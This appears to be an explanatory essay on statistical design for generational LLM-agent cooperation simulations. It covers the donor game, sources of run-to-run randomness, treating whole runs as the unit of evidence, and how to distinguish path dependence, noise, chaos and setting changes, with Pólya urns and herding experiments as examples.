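# Path dependence and run-to-run variance in generational simulations of agent cooperation

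## How a generational simulation of cooperation works

A generational simulation of cooperation is a computer experiment in which AI agents play a game where individual gain conflicts with the good of the group. After each game, new agents that have seen the remaining players' strategies replace the weakest players. The experimenter repeats this over several generations and records whether the group becomes more or less cooperative. The idea comes from the study of cultural evolution, which treats customs, skills and norms as information that people learn from one another, usually with changes, so that some versions spread and others disappear.

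Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran one of the first experiments of this kind with large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Several later studies build on their design or compare their results with it, and the design is simple enough to follow move by move.

### Agents and dilemmas

The agents in cooperation games are much simpler than what "AI agent" now usually means. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an AI agent as a model that pursues goals with the help of tools such as memory, a web browser and a computer interface, connected by extra software known as scaffolding. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explicitly uses the game theorist's definition, in which an agent is anything that selects actions according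 to a strategy. In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, an agent consists of a name, a one-sentence strategy and a stock of units. Whenever a decision is due, the software pastes these into a prompt along with the state of the game, and the model returns a number. All the agents in a simulation run on the same model, so the strategy sentence is the only lasting difference between them.

The game has to pose a cooperation problem, or social dilemma, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes as a situation in which selfish incentives diverge from the collective good. The paper's low-stakes example is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. A single user gains a little convenience this way, but nobody can book a table once everyone has such an assistant. Willis and colleagues give a more technical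 example, in which many assistants share an online service that slows down under load. Each assistant does best for its own user by sending as many requests as it can, but when they all do this, the service becomes slow for everyone.

### The donor game

Vallinder and Hughes chose the donor game, a dilemma with a long history in economics and biology. In the classic version, two players are paired at random, and one is randomly made the donor. The donor can either do nothing or pay a cost *c* to give the other player a larger benefit *b*. If everyone gives, the group grows richer over time, but in any single round the donor is better off keeping the money.

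Theorists use the game to study indirect reciprocity, in which a person helps someone because a third party may later reward the help. This requires players to have reputations. The simplest rule is to give only to players whose record of giving is good enough, and it resists plain free riders when *qb* > *c*, where *q* is the chance that the donor knows the recipient's record. But when there are no free riders, players who give to everybody do just as well as players who check records. They can therefore become common, and once they do, free riders prosper again. Donors can prevent this only if they know whom a recipient has refused as well as whether the recipient has refused, because a refusal helps the group only when the player refused is a free rider.

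In Vallinder and Hughes's version, 12 agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds. The software pairs them at random in every round, and each agent alternates between donor and recipient. The donor may give up any amount, and the recipient receives twice that amount. If both have 10 units and the donor gives 5, the donor is left with 5 and the recipient has 20.

Before deciding, the donor sees a short trace of what share of its units the recipient gave away the last time it was a donor, and to whom. The trace then shows what that earlier partner had given in the round before, and so on, for at most three steps. A typical trace in round 4 shows that the recipient gave 60% in round 3 to an agent that had given 50% in round 2 to a third agent that had given 50% in round 1. Donors in the first round have no trace to consult. The agents also do not know how many rounds there will be, so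 they cannot plan to keep everything in the last one.

Vallinder and Hughes wanted to exclude direct reciprocity, where one agent repays another for a favour. They write that no agent ever meets a former partner, but that cannot be literally true, since each agent has 11 possible partners and plays 12 rounds. When agents alternate between donating and receiving, however, a schedule can ensure that nobody donates twice to the same recipient.

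Average units per agent at the end of the game serve as the measure of cooperation. How this measure behaves is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose every donor always gives the same share *d*. If donors hold *x* and recipients hold *y*, then after one round they hold (1 − *d*)*x* and *y* + 2*dx*, and they swap roles. Repeating this 12 times from 10 units each, and allowing fractions of a unit, leads to these averages:

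| Share given by every donor in every round | Average units per agent after 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 10% | 19 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 80% | 5,413 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

Raising the share donated from 50% to 100% multiplies the score by about 78, because gifts compound. A moderate gap in generosity can therefore produce a large gap in final units, so it helps to look at donation shares alongside the totals.

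Compounding also gives an unfair advantage to the agents who receive in the last round. If everyone gives everything, those six agents finish with 61,440 units each and the other six with nothing, although all twelve behaved identically. Vallinder and Hughes therefore have each generation play the game twice, resetting stocks and traces in between, so that every agent is a recipient in the final round once. They rank the agents by their average over the two games.

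### From one generation to the next

The top six agents survive, and six newcomers replace the bottom six. In the first generation, the model wrote each strategy from only a description of the game. For a newcomer, the prompt also contains the six survivors' strategies and final scores, presented as advice, and an instruction to modify this advice into a strategy of the newcomer's own. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, a podcast interview with both authors, Hughes likens the newcomer to someone who has just moved to a village and looks at what the elders do before deciding how to behave. The group of 12 then plays again, and the cycle continues for ten generations.

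This arrangement meets the usual conditions for evolution, which are variation, transmission and selection. Strategies vary because the model samples its words with some randomness. The temperature, which Vallinder and Hughes set to 0.8, controls how often it picks a less likely word. Strategies pass from agent to agent through the advice in the newcomers' prompts. Some strategies have a better chance of lasting than others because only the richer half of the agents stays.

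Selection does not automatically favour generosity. An agent survives by finishing in the top half, and every gift makes a rival richer, so the ranking gives an agent another reason to keep its units unless the others reward giving. Unlike genetic mutation, the variation is also not blind. Vallinder points out in the interview that people usually invent things with an aim in mind, and a model rewriting advice to score well may likewise push it in a particular direction.

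A *generation* is one period of play by a fixed set of agents, after which newcomers replace some of them. In the donor game, it consists of two games of 12 rounds. The *founding generation* is the first, whose agents write their strategies without inherited advice. A *run* is one complete simulation, started afresh and played from the founding generation to the last. The *horizon* is the number of generations the experimenter observes in a run, in this case ten. One run of the donor game involves 66 written strategies, 12 by the founders and 54 by newcomers, and 1,440 decisions about how much to give, and chance can affect any of these strategies or decisions.

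A *seed* is the number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence of "random" numbers. Authors use the word loosely. Vallinder and Hughes describe their runs as having distinct random seeds, but they also explain that some providers offer no way to fix the randomness of a model's output and that they left it unfixed throughout, so their "seed" is in effect another word for a run. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, a proposed standard for documenting simulations with language models, likewise write of 20 seeds where they mean 20 simulations. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, by Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), the seed fixes only the arithmetic problems that the agents must solve and the choice of which successful agent to copy, while the model's answers can still vary.

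That market experiment also varies the basic design. Pilgrim and colleagues keep a population of 20 agents for 25 rounds, remove an agent only when it goes bankrupt, and replace it with one whose prompt is a reworded copy of a single profitable agent's prompt. The agents never learn how the market pays them, so they cannot plan to succeed in it. Willis and colleagues have the model write each strategy once and turn it into code, which lets them simulate 512 users who copy the choices of better-paid peers. The benchmark *CoopEval* (2026) similarly examines how a mixed society of models changes as it shifts towards whichever agents perform better.

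### One model, two runs

Two hypothetical runs of the donor game use the same model, prompts, temperature and number of agents. In run A, sampling happens to give the founding generation several strategies that open with a gift of at least half the donor's units. In run B, it happens to produce somewhat more cautious openings. Ten generations later, donors in run A give away 80% of what they hold, and the agents finish with about 5,400 units each. Donors in run B give away 10%, and the agents finish with 19 units each.

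Someone who saw only one of the runs would call the model cooperative if it was run A and selfish if it was run B. The average of the two, about 2,700 units, is a sensible summary if runs vary around one typical level. But it is misleading if the model's societies tend to end up either rich or poor depending on how they start (roughly, path dependence), because hardly any run would then finish near 2,700. Two runs are too few to tell which is the case, and they don't show whether run B would have recovered by generation 20. Each run does show that this model, under these settings, can end up in the state that run reached. Neither shows how often that happens, which is what someone deciding whether to deploy the model would want to know.

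Vallinder and Hughes observe that safety tests at the time mostly examined single exchanges between one model and one human, which reveal little about how many agents interact over a long time. Their generations are an idealised picture of repeated deployment. The break between two generations can stand for the moment when users drop an assistant that is doing worse than other people's, or when a company replaces an underperforming model or prompt. In a short conference version with the same title (Vallinder and Hughes, 2025), they call the work a first step towards a benchmark, a standard test on which developers can compare models. Hughes argues in the interview that developers attend to what the popular benchmarks measure, and that a poor score on a test like this one might lead a company to find the cause and adjust its training. Willis and colleagues have similar uses in mind. Some of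 their tests are for developers to run before release, while their simulation of users copying one another is meant to help the designers of shared systems see where cooperation needs extra support.

A game with 12 players is very different from a society full of AI assistants, and Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge many of the differences: real models are not released in distinct generations, real populations mix different models, and a model may behave quite differently in another dilemma. But even within the game, a benchmark score is supposed to describe the model, and readers take it that way. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* presents the donor game as a case study and suggests that the "dispositions" of models help to determine how such societies turn out. If runs can diverge as much as A and B do, whether the results support that reading depends on the number of runs. More runs would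 not cost much. At the prices Vallinder and Hughes paid in 2024, one complete run cost $10.21 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $6.90 with GPT-4o and 9 cents with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their main comparison uses five runs of each model, and their supplementary material adds ten more runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same settings.

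## What counts as one independent run

Five runs of the donor game produce 330 written strategies and 7,200 decisions about how much to give, but for most questions about how cooperation evolves, these count as five observations. This is because agents in the same run influence one another almost from the start, while separate runs share only the model and the settings.

### Where chance enters

Most of the randomness comes from the way a model writes. It produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. If token *i* has score *z_i* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

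exp(*z_i* / *T*) / Σ_j exp(*z_j* / *T*).

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from one run to the next, gives an example with four candidate tokens that score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The highest-scoring token has a probability of 87% at a temperature of 0.5, 64% at 1 and 45% at 2. At 0.8, the temperature used in the donor game, its probability would be 71%, so the model would pick another token more than a quarter of the time even though one is clearly the most likely.

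Often a different random draw changes only the wording. But one draw may produce a strategy that opens with a gift of 40% and another may produce one that opens with 60%, and the strategy then shapes every decision the agent makes. Hydari and Iqbal describe two loops through which a small difference can grow. Each token becomes part of the text the model uses to choose the next token, and each action changes the situation the agent faces next. The donor game adds a third loop, because newcomers read the survivors' strategies.

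The pairings are also random. Of two equally generous agents, the one that happens to receive from richer and more generous donors finishes higher and may survive in the other's place.

In some designs, such as the market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, a newcomer's parents (the agents it learns from) are chosen at random. In the donor game, every newcomer learns from all six survivors, so there is no random choice of parents. However, if nobody gives anything, all twelve agents finish with 10 units, and which six survive depends on how the software breaks ties.

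### What a seed fixes

A researcher who reuses a seed gets the same pairings and the same draw of parents, but that seed doesn't control the model's text, which the provider's computers usually generate. OpenAI offers its own seed setting, but its *Advanced usage* guide describes the resulting outputs as only "(mostly) deterministic". Microsoft describes its version as a best effort and warns that requests allowing longer outputs are generally less repeatable. In a forum post titled *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that OpenAI has marked the setting as deprecated and left it out of a newer interface. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature the user sets, so nobody could repeat the donor game on it at exactly 0.8.

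Setting the temperature to zero, where a provider allows it, makes the software take the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. The same prompt can still produce different text. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they go, the order can change the sum. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in a common 16-bit format, which has no numbers between 1 and about 1.008. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.008, but adding them to 1 one at a time gives exactly 1. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab identifies varying load, and therefore varying batch size, as the main reason that model services give different answers to the same prompt (quoted in Willison, 2025).

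Such tiny errors matter when two tokens are nearly tied, because one changed token then changes everything after it. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. With more precise 32-bit arithmetic, its accuracy did not vary. The two models that do not reason at length varied by less than 2 points even in the 16-bit format. Later work treats the problem as unsolved. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the same dependence on batches, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that the shifts in probability may also affect results above temperature zero, where the donor game is run.

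A published seed may therefore fix the pairings and leave every strategy free to vary. The variation in strategies makes a run harder to replay, but it doesn't harm the statistics, because two identical runs would amount to one observation recorded twice. To measure run-to-run variance, a researcher needs every source of chance to vary between runs as it would in a fresh experiment. If all five runs use the same pairings, for example, the spread between them excludes the variance due to pairings. Seeds are more useful for finding out where variance comes from, since a researcher can hold one source fixed and let another vary.

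Runs also lose their independence if anything passes between them, such as a shared library of strategies. A cache can also link runs, because it stores a model's answers and reuses them when the same prompt comes up again. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a cache to save money, and its version can also match prompts that are only similar. The founding agents of every donor game get almost the same prompt, so such a cache could give several supposedly independent runs the same founders.

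### Why the run is the unit of evidence

The founders' strategies are close to independent, because the model writes each one separately before anyone has played. Five runs therefore give 60 usable observations of how generous the model's first strategies are. Later behavior is less independent, because donors respond to what others have done from the second round on, and the six newcomers in the second generation have all read the same six strategies. By generation ten, a lucky draw in the founding generation may have affected all twelve agents, and averaging over them would not remove that effect.

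The size of the problem depends on the correlation *r* between agents in the same run. This is the share of the total variation among agents that lies between runs. At *r* = 0, two agents from the same run are no more alike than two agents from different runs, and at *r* = 1 all agents in a run are identical. If a single agent's result has variance σ², the average of *m* agents from one run has variance

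(σ² / *m*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

For independent agents it would be σ² / *m*. Dividing *m* by the extra factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent agents that would carry the same information:

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

With 12 agents and a correlation of 0.8, this is 12 / 9.8, or about 1.2.

| Correlation within a run | Independent agents that 12 agents are worth |
|---|---|
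| 0 | 12 |
| 0.03 | 9.0 |
| 0.13 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 |

Larger groups help little, because a run's effective sample size cannot exceed 1/*r* however many agents it has. At a correlation of *r* = 0.8, a million agents provide only as much information as 1.25 independent agents.

The 0.8 is only an illustration, as Vallinder and Hughes do not report a correlation for their agents, but the actual figure could be that high. Suppose half of all runs end like run A, with agents giving 80% on average, and half like run B, with agents giving 10%, while individual agents differ from their run's average by a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The variance between runs is then 35² and the variance within them 10², so *r* is 0.92 and the twelve agents count as about 1.1 independent observations.

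Individual agents are still useful data for comparisons within a run. A researcher can test, for example, whether generous agents outscore mean ones in the same society, and having more agents makes that comparison more precise. Testing whether the same pattern would appear in another society requires comparing separate runs.

### An experiment with identical copies

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested how interaction affects copies of one model. Each run had eight copies of the language model Qwen3-122B, which differed only in a private brief about how to divide a budget. Four copies received one brief and four received another. The budget was a $10 million community grant in one scenario and a company's $5 million fund for adapting to AI in the other. In the social condition, copies with the same brief held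 six-turn conversations in pairs for 30 rounds. In the brief-only condition, the copies read their briefs and did not talk to each other.

Before and after each run, every copy answered a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets. It scores five traits from 1 to 5. The researchers added up how far each copy's traits had moved in either direction, then averaged the totals over the eight copies to get one number per run.

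| Condition | Runs per scenario | Average drift, community grant | Average drift, company fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief and 30 rounds of conversation | 8 | 1.680 | 1.625 |
| Brief and 30 rounds of solo reasoning | 5 | 1.450 | 1.425 |
| Brief only | 5 | 0.762 | 0.713 |

The copies that talked drifted further than the brief-only copies by 0.917 and 0.912, or about 0.18 points per trait. Zheng and colleagues used an exact permutation test to check whether this could be chance. If conversation made no difference, the labels "social" and "brief only" would be interchangeable, and there are 1,287 ways to assign them to 13 runs. In the grant scenario, every social run drifted further than every brief-only run, so no other assignment gives as large a difference, and *p* is 1/1,287, or 0.0008. In the company scenario, *p* is 0.0039, or 5 assignments out of 1,287.

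The earlier analysis of individual agents gave *p*-values below one in ten million and one in a million for the same two differences. With only thirteen runs, the *p*-value cannot fall below 0.0008, however large the difference. Both methods lead to the same conclusion here, but with a weaker effect, the agent-level analysis could easily have made noise look like a real difference.

Random answering does not explain the result. When the researchers repeated the questionnaire at temperature zero, the brief-only copies gave the same answers before and after, while the differences between the two conditions rose to 1.227 and 1.094.

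The solo-reasoning control fits the paper's title less well. Copies in this control had the same briefs and the same number of model calls, but each reasoned privately about the budget. They still drifted further than the brief-only copies, by 0.688 (*p* = 0.0159) and 0.713 (*p* = 0.0079), about three quarters of the effect of conversation. Having partners added only 0.230 and 0.200, which could well be chance (*p* = 0.143 and 0.392). The experiment is therefore good evidence that copies change as they build up a history, but much weaker evidence that other agents cause the change. The cause matters because agents that drift privately can remain independent of one another.

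Zheng and colleagues also estimated the within-run correlation directly, and it was low: −0.079 and 0.034 in the social condition, and 0.129 and 0.043 in the brief-only condition. The highest value comes from copies that never interacted, which suggests that estimates from so few runs are mostly noise. Taken at face value, the social-condition estimates make eight copies that had talked equivalent to between 6.5 and 8 independent ones. These figures measure only how far the agents drifted, and agents could become more alike in other ways. The wording of their views on the budget converged within the groups that talked, but not among the solo reasoners.

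The effect also varies by model. In runs with other models, the extra drift was 1.645 and 1.289 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash but only 0.112 and 0.003 for GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers measured the effect immediately after the conversations, so it may not last, and they did not test whether it changes anything beyond questionnaire answers. Their agents also did not compete, inherit strategies or replace one another. Agents in the donor game do all three, so those in the same run have more opportunity to become alike.

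The advice to calculate uncertainty from runs still holds, because a run-level analysis is valid whatever the correlation between agents in the same run. An agent-level analysis is valid only if that correlation is close to zero, and researchers can't know that without doing several runs.

### What a larger population can do

When agents are nearly independent, averages vary less in larger populations. The standard deviation of the average of *N* agents is σ/√*N*, where σ is the standard deviation for individual agents, so a hundred times as many agents means a tenth of the noise. If individual founders' opening gifts have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the standard deviation of their average is 2.9 points with 12 founders and 0.29 points with 1,200.

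Guan and colleagues simulated how opinions spread among a billion agents, using the question of whether the Earth is flat as a test. The best-connected fifth of the agents are "influencers", and in each of 100 rounds a random 1% of them try to persuade their contacts. A billion agents would need too many calls to a language model, so a small program trained to imitate the model's responses determines which agents change their minds.

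The researchers varied one source of chance at a time. In the first test, they ran the simulation five times with different seeds and no live calls to the language model, so the runs differed in which influencers were randomly chosen. The standard deviation between runs never exceeded 0.006% of the average number of agents holding an opinion. In the second test, they kept the seed fixed and had the language model handle half of the interactions. Across five runs, the spread peaked between 0.14% and 0.34%, depending on the opinion.

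Guan and colleagues describe the second spread as about two orders of magnitude larger, but that test had a million agents instead of a billion. The smaller population alone should make the relative spread about 32 times larger, and the actual increase was between 38 and 56 times. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the extra noise came from the model. Both results are close to what independent random choices would produce. If each of *N* agents picked one of three opinions at random, the spread relative to the average would be √(2/*N*), which is 0.0045% for a billion agents, 0.14% for a million and 41% for 12.

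Guan and colleagues conclude from the first test that the findings of a single run are not due to its random seed. That is reasonable for their simulation, because influencers persuade other agents, who never persuade anyone, and there are no generations or selection. A chance event in the first round changes some opinions but has no further effect.

In the donor game, an early accident may instead grow. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation tends to grow if it starts above some threshold and to collapse if it starts below it. A larger population makes the founding average more predictable, but it makes the final outcome predictable only if the typical founding average is clearly on one side of the threshold. Suppose the typical average is 1 point above the threshold, with the same standard deviation of 10 points among founders. About 36% of runs with 12 founders would start below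 the threshold, compared with fewer than one in 3,000 runs with 1,200 founders. But if the typical average is exactly at the threshold, half of all runs start below it whatever the population size, and one run of a billion agents could still end in cooperation while another ends in collapse.

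## Path dependence, noise and sensitivity to small changes

Path dependence is only one reason two runs with apparently the same settings can end with very different results. Both runs may still be fluctuating around a common level, or someone may have unknowingly changed a setting between them. Distinguishing these cases requires a definition of path dependence precise enough to test. Economists developed one while debating how much history matters to markets.

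### What path dependence means

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. At first they use both. Chance then puts one side ahead, and something as small as a dog running into the road may decide which. Drivers are better off joining the side that is ahead, and eventually everyone uses it.

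Arthur calls a process *ergodic* if different sequences of small events almost certainly lead to the same outcome in the long run. Let *z_n* be one technology's market share after *n* people have chosen, and let *z′_n* be its share in another history with different small events. The process is ergodic if |*z_n* − *z′_n*| goes to zero with probability one as *n* grows.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models two kinds of buyer who arrive in random order and prefer different technologies. If each technology improves as more people adopt it, a chance run of one kind of buyer can put their technology so far ahead that everyone chooses it from then on, including buyers who would otherwise prefer the other. Arthur calls this lock-in. If each technology instead gets worse as more people adopt it, as when good sites for hydroelectric dams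 run out, buyers turn to whichever is behind and the early luck averages out.

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, defines path-dependent processes as those that are not ergodic and so cannot escape their history. A process is path-dependent, for example, if it has two or more states that it cannot leave once it has entered them. David uses "lock-in" to mean that a system has entered the region around a stable state, whether or not that state is a bad one. Only an outside shock can then move the system out of that region.

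*Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. One is that what happens in one period may affect the next. The other, much stronger claim is that the long-run distribution of outcomes may depend on the past. Nearly every generational simulation fits the weaker claim, because newcomers learn from survivors. The stronger claim is the one that matters for judging a model. It holds when early events change which long-run outcome a run reaches, or how likely each outcome is.

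Page also recalls a theorem that makes it hard for the stronger claim to hold. If a process has finitely many states and fixed rules, and can get from any state to any other, it has only one long-run distribution, whatever happened early on. Taken literally, the donor game meets these conditions. Strategies have a limited length, the rules never change, and at a temperature of 0.8 every token has some chance of appearing (unless the software excludes the least likely ones). A selfish society could therefore turn generous through luck in what its newcomers write. But as Page notes, with very many states the wait can be so long that the prediction is meaningless. For these simulations, path dependence is therefore always relative to a time horizon, meaning that early events still matter after as many generations as anyone cares about.

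### The Pólya urn

The standard example of chance having lasting effects is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it along with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely.

Suppose the urn holds *N* balls, of which *r* are red, so that the red share is *x* = *r*/*N*. With probability *x* the next draw is red and the share becomes (*r* + 1)/(*N* + 1). Otherwise it becomes *r*/(*N* + 1). The expected new share is

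*x*(*r* + 1)/(*N* + 1) + (1 − *x*)*r*/(*N* + 1) = (*r* + *x*)/(*N* + 1) = *x*.

On average, a draw does not change the share. Every urn starts at one half, so the average over many urns stays at one half.

Each urn nevertheless settles on its own share, because later draws change the share less. A red draw raises the share by (1 − *x*)/(*N* + 1) and a black draw lowers it by *x*/(*N* + 1). The first draw moves the share from 1/2 to 1/3 or 2/3, while the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Urns with 9 red balls out of 12 settle at 75% on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. With 900 red balls out of 1,200, the standard deviation is only 1.2 points.

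Chance alone determines where an urn settles. Any particular sequence of *n* draws with *k* reds has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, and there are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such sequences. Their product is 1/(*n* + 1) for every *k*, so every number of reds is equally likely. An urn is as likely to end below 10% red as between 45% and 55%.

Mailler (2023) shows that the final share of red balls follows a Beta distribution whose two parameters are the initial numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour, this distribution is uniform and has a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. The standard deviation falls to 14 points with six of each and 1.4 with 600 of each. Starting with more balls therefore makes the final share vary less between urns, but each urn still settles at whatever share it happens to reach.

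In the urn, only the numbers of red and black draws matter, not their order. Page therefore calls it "phat-dependent", an anagram of "path-dependent", and reserves the latter term for processes in which the order can matter too. The donor game also discards most of its history, so an early accident can have a lasting effect only through the strategies it leaves behind.

Page shows that a self-reinforcing process need not be path dependent. In one of his urns, drawing either colour makes that colour more likely next time, but brown always takes over because its reinforcement is far stronger. Page suspects that petrol cars would similarly have beaten steam and electric ones in almost any rerun of history, although all three technologies benefited from wider use. So evidence that generous survivors inspire generous newcomers does not show that a model's societies could have ended up selfish.

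### Other ways for two runs to differ

In the hypothetical runs of the donor game, donors ended up giving away 80% of their units in run A and 10% in run B. Let *x* be the average share that donors give in one generation, and suppose the founders gave 50% in run A and 40% in run B. How the gap changes depends on the rule that links *x* in one generation to *x* in the next.

Suppose the cooperation rate has a threshold at 45%. Above it, each generation closes half the distance to 80%, and below it, half the distance to 10%. Two runs that start just above and just below the threshold reach 79.9% and 10.1% by generation 10. A little random variation affects which level a run approaches only if the run is near the threshold, where it can push the run to the other side in the first few generations. The outcome is then path dependent, because early chance events determine where the run settles.

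Without a threshold, each generation might instead close half the distance to 45%, from above or below, while chance adds or subtracts a few points. The founders' 10-point gap then accounts for 5 points of the difference between runs in generation 2 and 0.02 points in generation 10. Early noise fades in the same way, so any difference remaining in generation 10 comes from chance in the last few generations, and the order of the runs may have reversed by generation 15.

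Chaos can make runs diverge without any randomness. In a simple example, if one generation gives a fraction *x*, the next gives 4*x*(1 − *x*). This society overreacts, because a generation that gives half is followed by one that gives everything, and then by one that gives nothing. If the founders give 40% in one run and 40.1% in another, the runs look almost the same for several generations, but they give 92% and 47% in generation 10, and 30% and nearly 100% in generation 11. Mathematicians call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions. The gap between the runs keeps changing, but over a long enough period both will almost certainly average about 50%.

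David criticises the economists Liebowitz and Margolis for equating path dependence with chaos. Page also distinguishes the two, because sensitivity to initial conditions is a property of deterministic systems, whereas in early path dependence chance events shift the probabilities of later outcomes without determining them. Vallinder and Hughes call the variation between their runs "sensitive dependence on initial conditions", although their simulation involves chance at every stage.

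The gap could also come from a difference in settings. If the provider updated the model between the two runs, the old version might lead every society towards 80% and the new version towards 10%. The gap would last even though the founders did not cause it.

Records of past runs may not be enough to distinguish path dependence from fixed differences between agents. *Inferring cumulative advantage from longitudinal records* (2023) proves that for any model in which people differ in fixed talent, some path-dependent model predicts the same histories of success, and vice versa.

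The Pólya urn gives a simple case. Replace each urn with a biased coin whose probability of heads, *p*, somebody has picked uniformly between 0 and 1. A particular sequence with *k* heads in *n* tosses then has probability

∫ *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) d*p* = *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. This is exactly the figure for the urn. No number of records could show whether they came from urns, which reached their shares by luck, or from coins that had them all along. An experimenter can find out by starting again, because the same coin will return to its old share and a fresh urn will probably settle on a new one.

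### Reruns, copies and explained variance

The basic test is to rerun the simulation from the same starting point, with identical settings but new random draws. If the outcomes differ, known differences in settings are not the cause. However, reruns alone do not show when the outcomes diverged.

To find out when a run's outcome became settled, a researcher can copy the run at different generations and let several copies from each continue, each with its own randomness. The copies must include everything that affects the future. In the donor game, this means the survivors' strategies and scores, plus memories and message histories if the agents have them.

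| Why runs differ | Reruns from the same start | Copies made at generation *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Path dependence | Settle in different states | Agree more often the later the copying |
| Noise that washes out | Fluctuate around one level | After long enough, vary as much as fresh runs |
| Chaos without randomness | Match if the starts are exactly equal, diverge if they differ slightly | Match if the copies are exact |
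| Different settings | Agree as long as the settings match, apart from noise | End at the level their settings favour |

Copies also make it possible to put a number on the influence of the early state. Let *X* be the state at generation *k* and *Y* the final outcome, such as the share donors give in generation 10. The variance of *Y* splits into two parts:

Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y*|*X*]) + E[Var(*Y*|*X*)].

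E[*Y*|*X*] is the average outcome of runs that pass through state *X*, so Var(E[*Y*|*X*]) measures how much these averages differ between early states. E[Var(*Y*|*X*)] is the average spread among copies that start from the same state. The share of variance that the early state explains is

Var(E[*Y*|*X*]) / Var(*Y*),

which runs from 0, when the early state makes no difference to the average outcome, to 1, when it settles the outcome completely.

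Suppose half of all runs end generously, at 80%, and half end at 10%, so the total variance is 35², or 1,225. Half of the founding generations start above the threshold. If 70% of those runs end generously, compared with 30% of the others, the average outcomes are 59% and 31%. Their variance is 14², or 196, so the founders' side of the threshold explains 16% of the total. If the chances have moved to 95% and 5% by generation 3, the same calculation gives 81%, which means that most of the outcome was settled between the founding generation and generation 3.

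With *c* copies per run, the variance of the family averages overstates Var(E[*Y*|*X*]) because some luck remains in each average. Subtracting 1/*c* times the average within-family variance corrects for this. Researchers who have no copies can correlate the final outcome with an early measure such as the founders' average gift. Apart from sampling error, the squared correlation is a lower limit on how much the full early state explains, because one number omits much about the strategies and a straight line fits a threshold poorly.

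The explained share also depends on how much later the outcome is measured. In the Pólya urn, the opening draw explains (*n* + 2)/(3*n*) of the variance after *n* draws, which is 40% after 10 draws, 34% after 100, and never less than a third. Page contrasts this with a balancing urn, where each new ball has the opposite colour to the one drawn and the proportion of each colour approaches one half. In that urn, the opening draw explains 0.8% of the variance after 10 draws and about a thousandth of a percent after 100. A share that levels off above zero suggests path dependence, while one that keeps falling towards zero suggests noise. However, a slow fall can look level over ten generations.

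### Herding in parallel worlds

A music chart has some of the feedback of a Pólya urn, since each download makes a song look more popular to the next listener. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this on people in two experiments. Each used nine parallel online markets with the same 48 unfamiliar songs, and eight of the nine displayed download counts. Success was more unequal and less predictable in the markets with counts, especially where songs were listed in order of popularity. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes this work and adapts it for language models.

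Hashemi and colleagues generated 48 new songs and gave agents the titles and lyrics without sound. Each agent had a persona with favourite genres. The agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and recommended as many of the four as it liked. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran one independent world of 1,440 agents, who did not see how many recommendations each song had. They also ran 16 influence worlds of 720 agents each. In eight of these, agents saw the recommendation counts beside titles in random order (weak influence). In the other eight, they saw the counts beside titles ranked by count (strong influence). Agents acted once each, in sequence, so in the influence worlds every recommendation raised the count that later agents saw.

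Unpredictability here is the average difference in a song's share of recommendations between two worlds, across all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs. Random halves of the independent agents hardly differed. When agents could see the counts, the worlds diverged for every model. The models and songs were the same in both conditions, so this is good evidence that feedback was amplifying chance.

All 13 models were less predictable than people under weak influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people, but the eight models that do not reason at length were on average more than twice as unpredictable as people. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 did not make those eight models more predictable under strong influence.

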